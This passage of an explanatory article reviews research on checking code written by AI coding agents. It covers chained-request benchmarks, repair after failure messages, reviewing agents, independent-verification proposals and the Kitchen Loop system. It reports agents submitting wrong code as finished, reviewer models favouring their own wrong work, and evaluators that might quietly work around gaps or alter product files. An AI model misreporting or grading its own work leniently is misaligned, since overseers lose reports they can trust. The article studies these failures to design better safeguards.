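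Who wrote the earlier code mattered much less. When every earlier request had passed its tests, agents scored between 3.6 points lower and 0.8 points higher on their own code than on the developers'. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, an agent's changes for a later request made a previously passing test fail, usually one for the agent's own earlier work.

The projects were mostly small, with a median of about 420 lines of code at the start of the first chain. Language models wrote and checked the specifications. Two models had failed to solve about a fifth of them in earlier trials. The developers' patches passed every hidden test, but some requests may still have been unclear.

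### One message and one repair

The researchers then added a minimal outside check. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59% on average. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points across the ten models and was clearly greater than zero for seven of them. After a successful repair, the next request failed no more often than it did on code that had been correct all along.

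Starting again on the same code without the message didn't help, so the agents benefited from learning that something was wrong. But the repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke, and they added between 47 and 294 model calls per chain.

More information worked better than more attempts. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, repeating the bare message up to eight times raised the share of failures repaired from 30% to 54–59%, with little gain after the fourth round. Naming the failing tests once led to about as many repairs as sending the bare message three times.

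In these experiments, the message came from hidden tests that caught every failure the benchmark counts. A user who tries a feature will miss some of those failures but can describe what went wrong, which is more useful than a rejection with no explanation.

### Can another agent send the message?

A user doesn't have the hidden tests, so the researchers tried replacing them with a reviewing agent. Each of the ten models judged 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, and could write and run its own tests. On average, the models were right 53% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

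Seven of the models were too lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter, but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, rejecting 23% of the wrong implementations and 8% of the correct ones. Each of the OpenAI models was much more likely to accept its own wrong implementations (68% to 82%) than those by other models (37% to 52%).

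These were hard cases, since an agent had already submitted each wrong implementation as finished. The reviewers also lacked some advantages that Anthropic's evaluator had. It had agreed on detailed criteria beforehand, and an engineer had refined its instructions. But Anthropic didn't count the faults its evaluator missed, so we don't know how much those advantages helped.

Locking the tests an agent writes from the specification doesn't solve the problem either. In a smaller experiment, four models wrote sets of tests without seeing any code. Depending on the model, only 30% to 56% of the sets passed on the developers' correct program, so a harness that required every test to pass would have rejected correct work 44% to 70% of the time.

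### The case for independent assurance

Sion and April propose a fuller separation, modelled on the independent verification that safety-critical software already requires. A builder writes the program, a verifier gathers evidence about it, and a person decides whether to release it. The builder's own tests are never sufficient evidence.

Before any code exists, the person approves a verification contract, which lists what the verifier must demonstrate. In one example, users of a document service may read only the documents they own. The contract breaks this rule into claims that a test could refute, such as "no search or export by one user ever returns another user's document." It also specifies the evidence required, for instance that the tests detect every deliberately broken version of the access checks. Questions the specification leaves open, such as whether an administrator may read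 everything, stay in the contract for the person to answer.

The verifier works in two stages, as in the experiment, and freezes its first tests before it reads the code. If the program fails, the builder receives the input, the observed behaviour and the requirement it violated, but not the test or a suggested fix. The builder may reject a counterexample that contradicts the specification. The verifier never repairs the program, because it would then be judging its own work. Its final report lists both what it verified and what it didn't.

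Their experiment tested only part of this proposal. The verifiers worked directly from the specification, without an approved contract, and no person used a report to decide whether to release the code. The experiment supports writing tests before reading the code. Out of 230 combinations of a planted fault and a run, both sets of tests caught the fault in 186. Only the tests written from the specification caught it in another 27, and only the tests written after reading the code caught it in seven.

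This two-stage verification used about 126,000 tokens per service, in addition to those the builder used. Since every program the builder wrote was correct, the experiment couldn't measure how often the verifier would stop a faulty release. But the verifier would have blocked two correct programs, even after the researchers set aside the tests they had identified as invalid. The tests those programs failed required the service to accept passwords made of characters that can't be encoded, although the specification left this open.

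### The Kitchen Loop

*The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes a system that has run on two financial software products. Agents use each product as a customer would, report what breaks, and repair it. Roy wants their work checked by "unbeatable" tests, which compare the result with something the code's author can't fake. For a program that trades digital currencies, such a test runs a trade on a copy of the real network and checks that the account balances changed by the right amounts.

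For new features, the agent that wrote the code also writes a test card, a list of exact commands and exact expected outputs. At least one command must check that the feature rejects bad input. A fresh agent, the evaluator, receives the card and a clean copy of the project, but no explanation of the code. Roy uses the weakest available model as the evaluator, because a stronger one might work around a gap in the instructions without mentioning it. If the evaluator changes any product file, the run fails automatically. If the card is unclear, the evaluator reports a fault in the card, not the product.

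Roy's main example is a service for testing trading strategies on past data. It had 38 passing unit tests, but nobody had started it and sent it a request. It accepted every job and then immediately failed, because the agent had never connected the data sources and fee calculations. A card that required a completed job would have exposed this. But the coding agent writes the card, and an evaluator that follows it exactly can't add a case the agent overlooked.

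The results are harder to assess. Over more than 285 rounds of work, the system merged at least 1,094 pull requests, and its regression tests detected no regressions. Roy notes that the products could still have had bugs the tests didn't cover. Roy also didn't compare the system with the same system without test cards. For about 20 rounds, the demonstration tests for one product couldn't check anything because an access key was missing. That period includes a run of 16 rounds in which the agents found no new bugs, which Roy presents as a sign of maturity. A part of the system separate from the demonstration tests did that searching.

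The second product produces market signals, and Roy tested its quality checks by planting bad ones. The detection rate for signals that were true but out of date or unimportant stayed at 33% for more than 70 rounds. A panel of three language models caught between none and two of the planted signals per round, with no lasting improvement. Fixed rules for recognising stale claims then raised the rate to 100%, where it stayed for more than 40 rounds. Those rules came from failures already seen, so the 100% rate is weaker evidence of how well the checks would catch new kinds of bad signal.

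### The cost of an outside check

One objection to having people approve the tests is that they delegate work to agents because they don't have time to check it. Roy cites a study in which 90.6% of pull requests written by agents received no human review. Agarwal and colleagues found that many people who review specifications read only part of them. Anthropic's feature list had over 200 entries and a single sprint had 27 criteria, so approving every one would take a long time. Sion and April reply that a contract grows with the number of requirements and risks, not with the amount of code. That makes it shorter than the program, but a busy person may still not have time to read it closely.

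An outside check can also be wrong. Some human-written tests in SWE-bench Verified were faulty even after screening, and TiCoder's users sometimes supplied the wrong expected output. The software that runs the tests can fail too, as it did in Sion and April's experiment.

A false alarm does less harm when the agent can disagree with it. BOBA rejected correct submissions at random and asked two models to repair them. The work still passed afterwards in about 98% of cases. Rejecting one correct submission in ten reduced the share of completed projects by at most two percentage points, while rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit of the outside check. The models were told only that something was wrong, and they could leave their code unchanged. An agent can't do that when a wrong test blocks the run until the code passes.

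This makes it easier to justify using a fallible outside check to report problems than to block work automatically. It also suggests using limited human time as the BOBA researchers advise: users try a feature before requesting another that depends on it, and describe what they saw if it doesn't work. For the customer table, that could mean looking for Ann's two addresses before asking the agent to send the newsletter.
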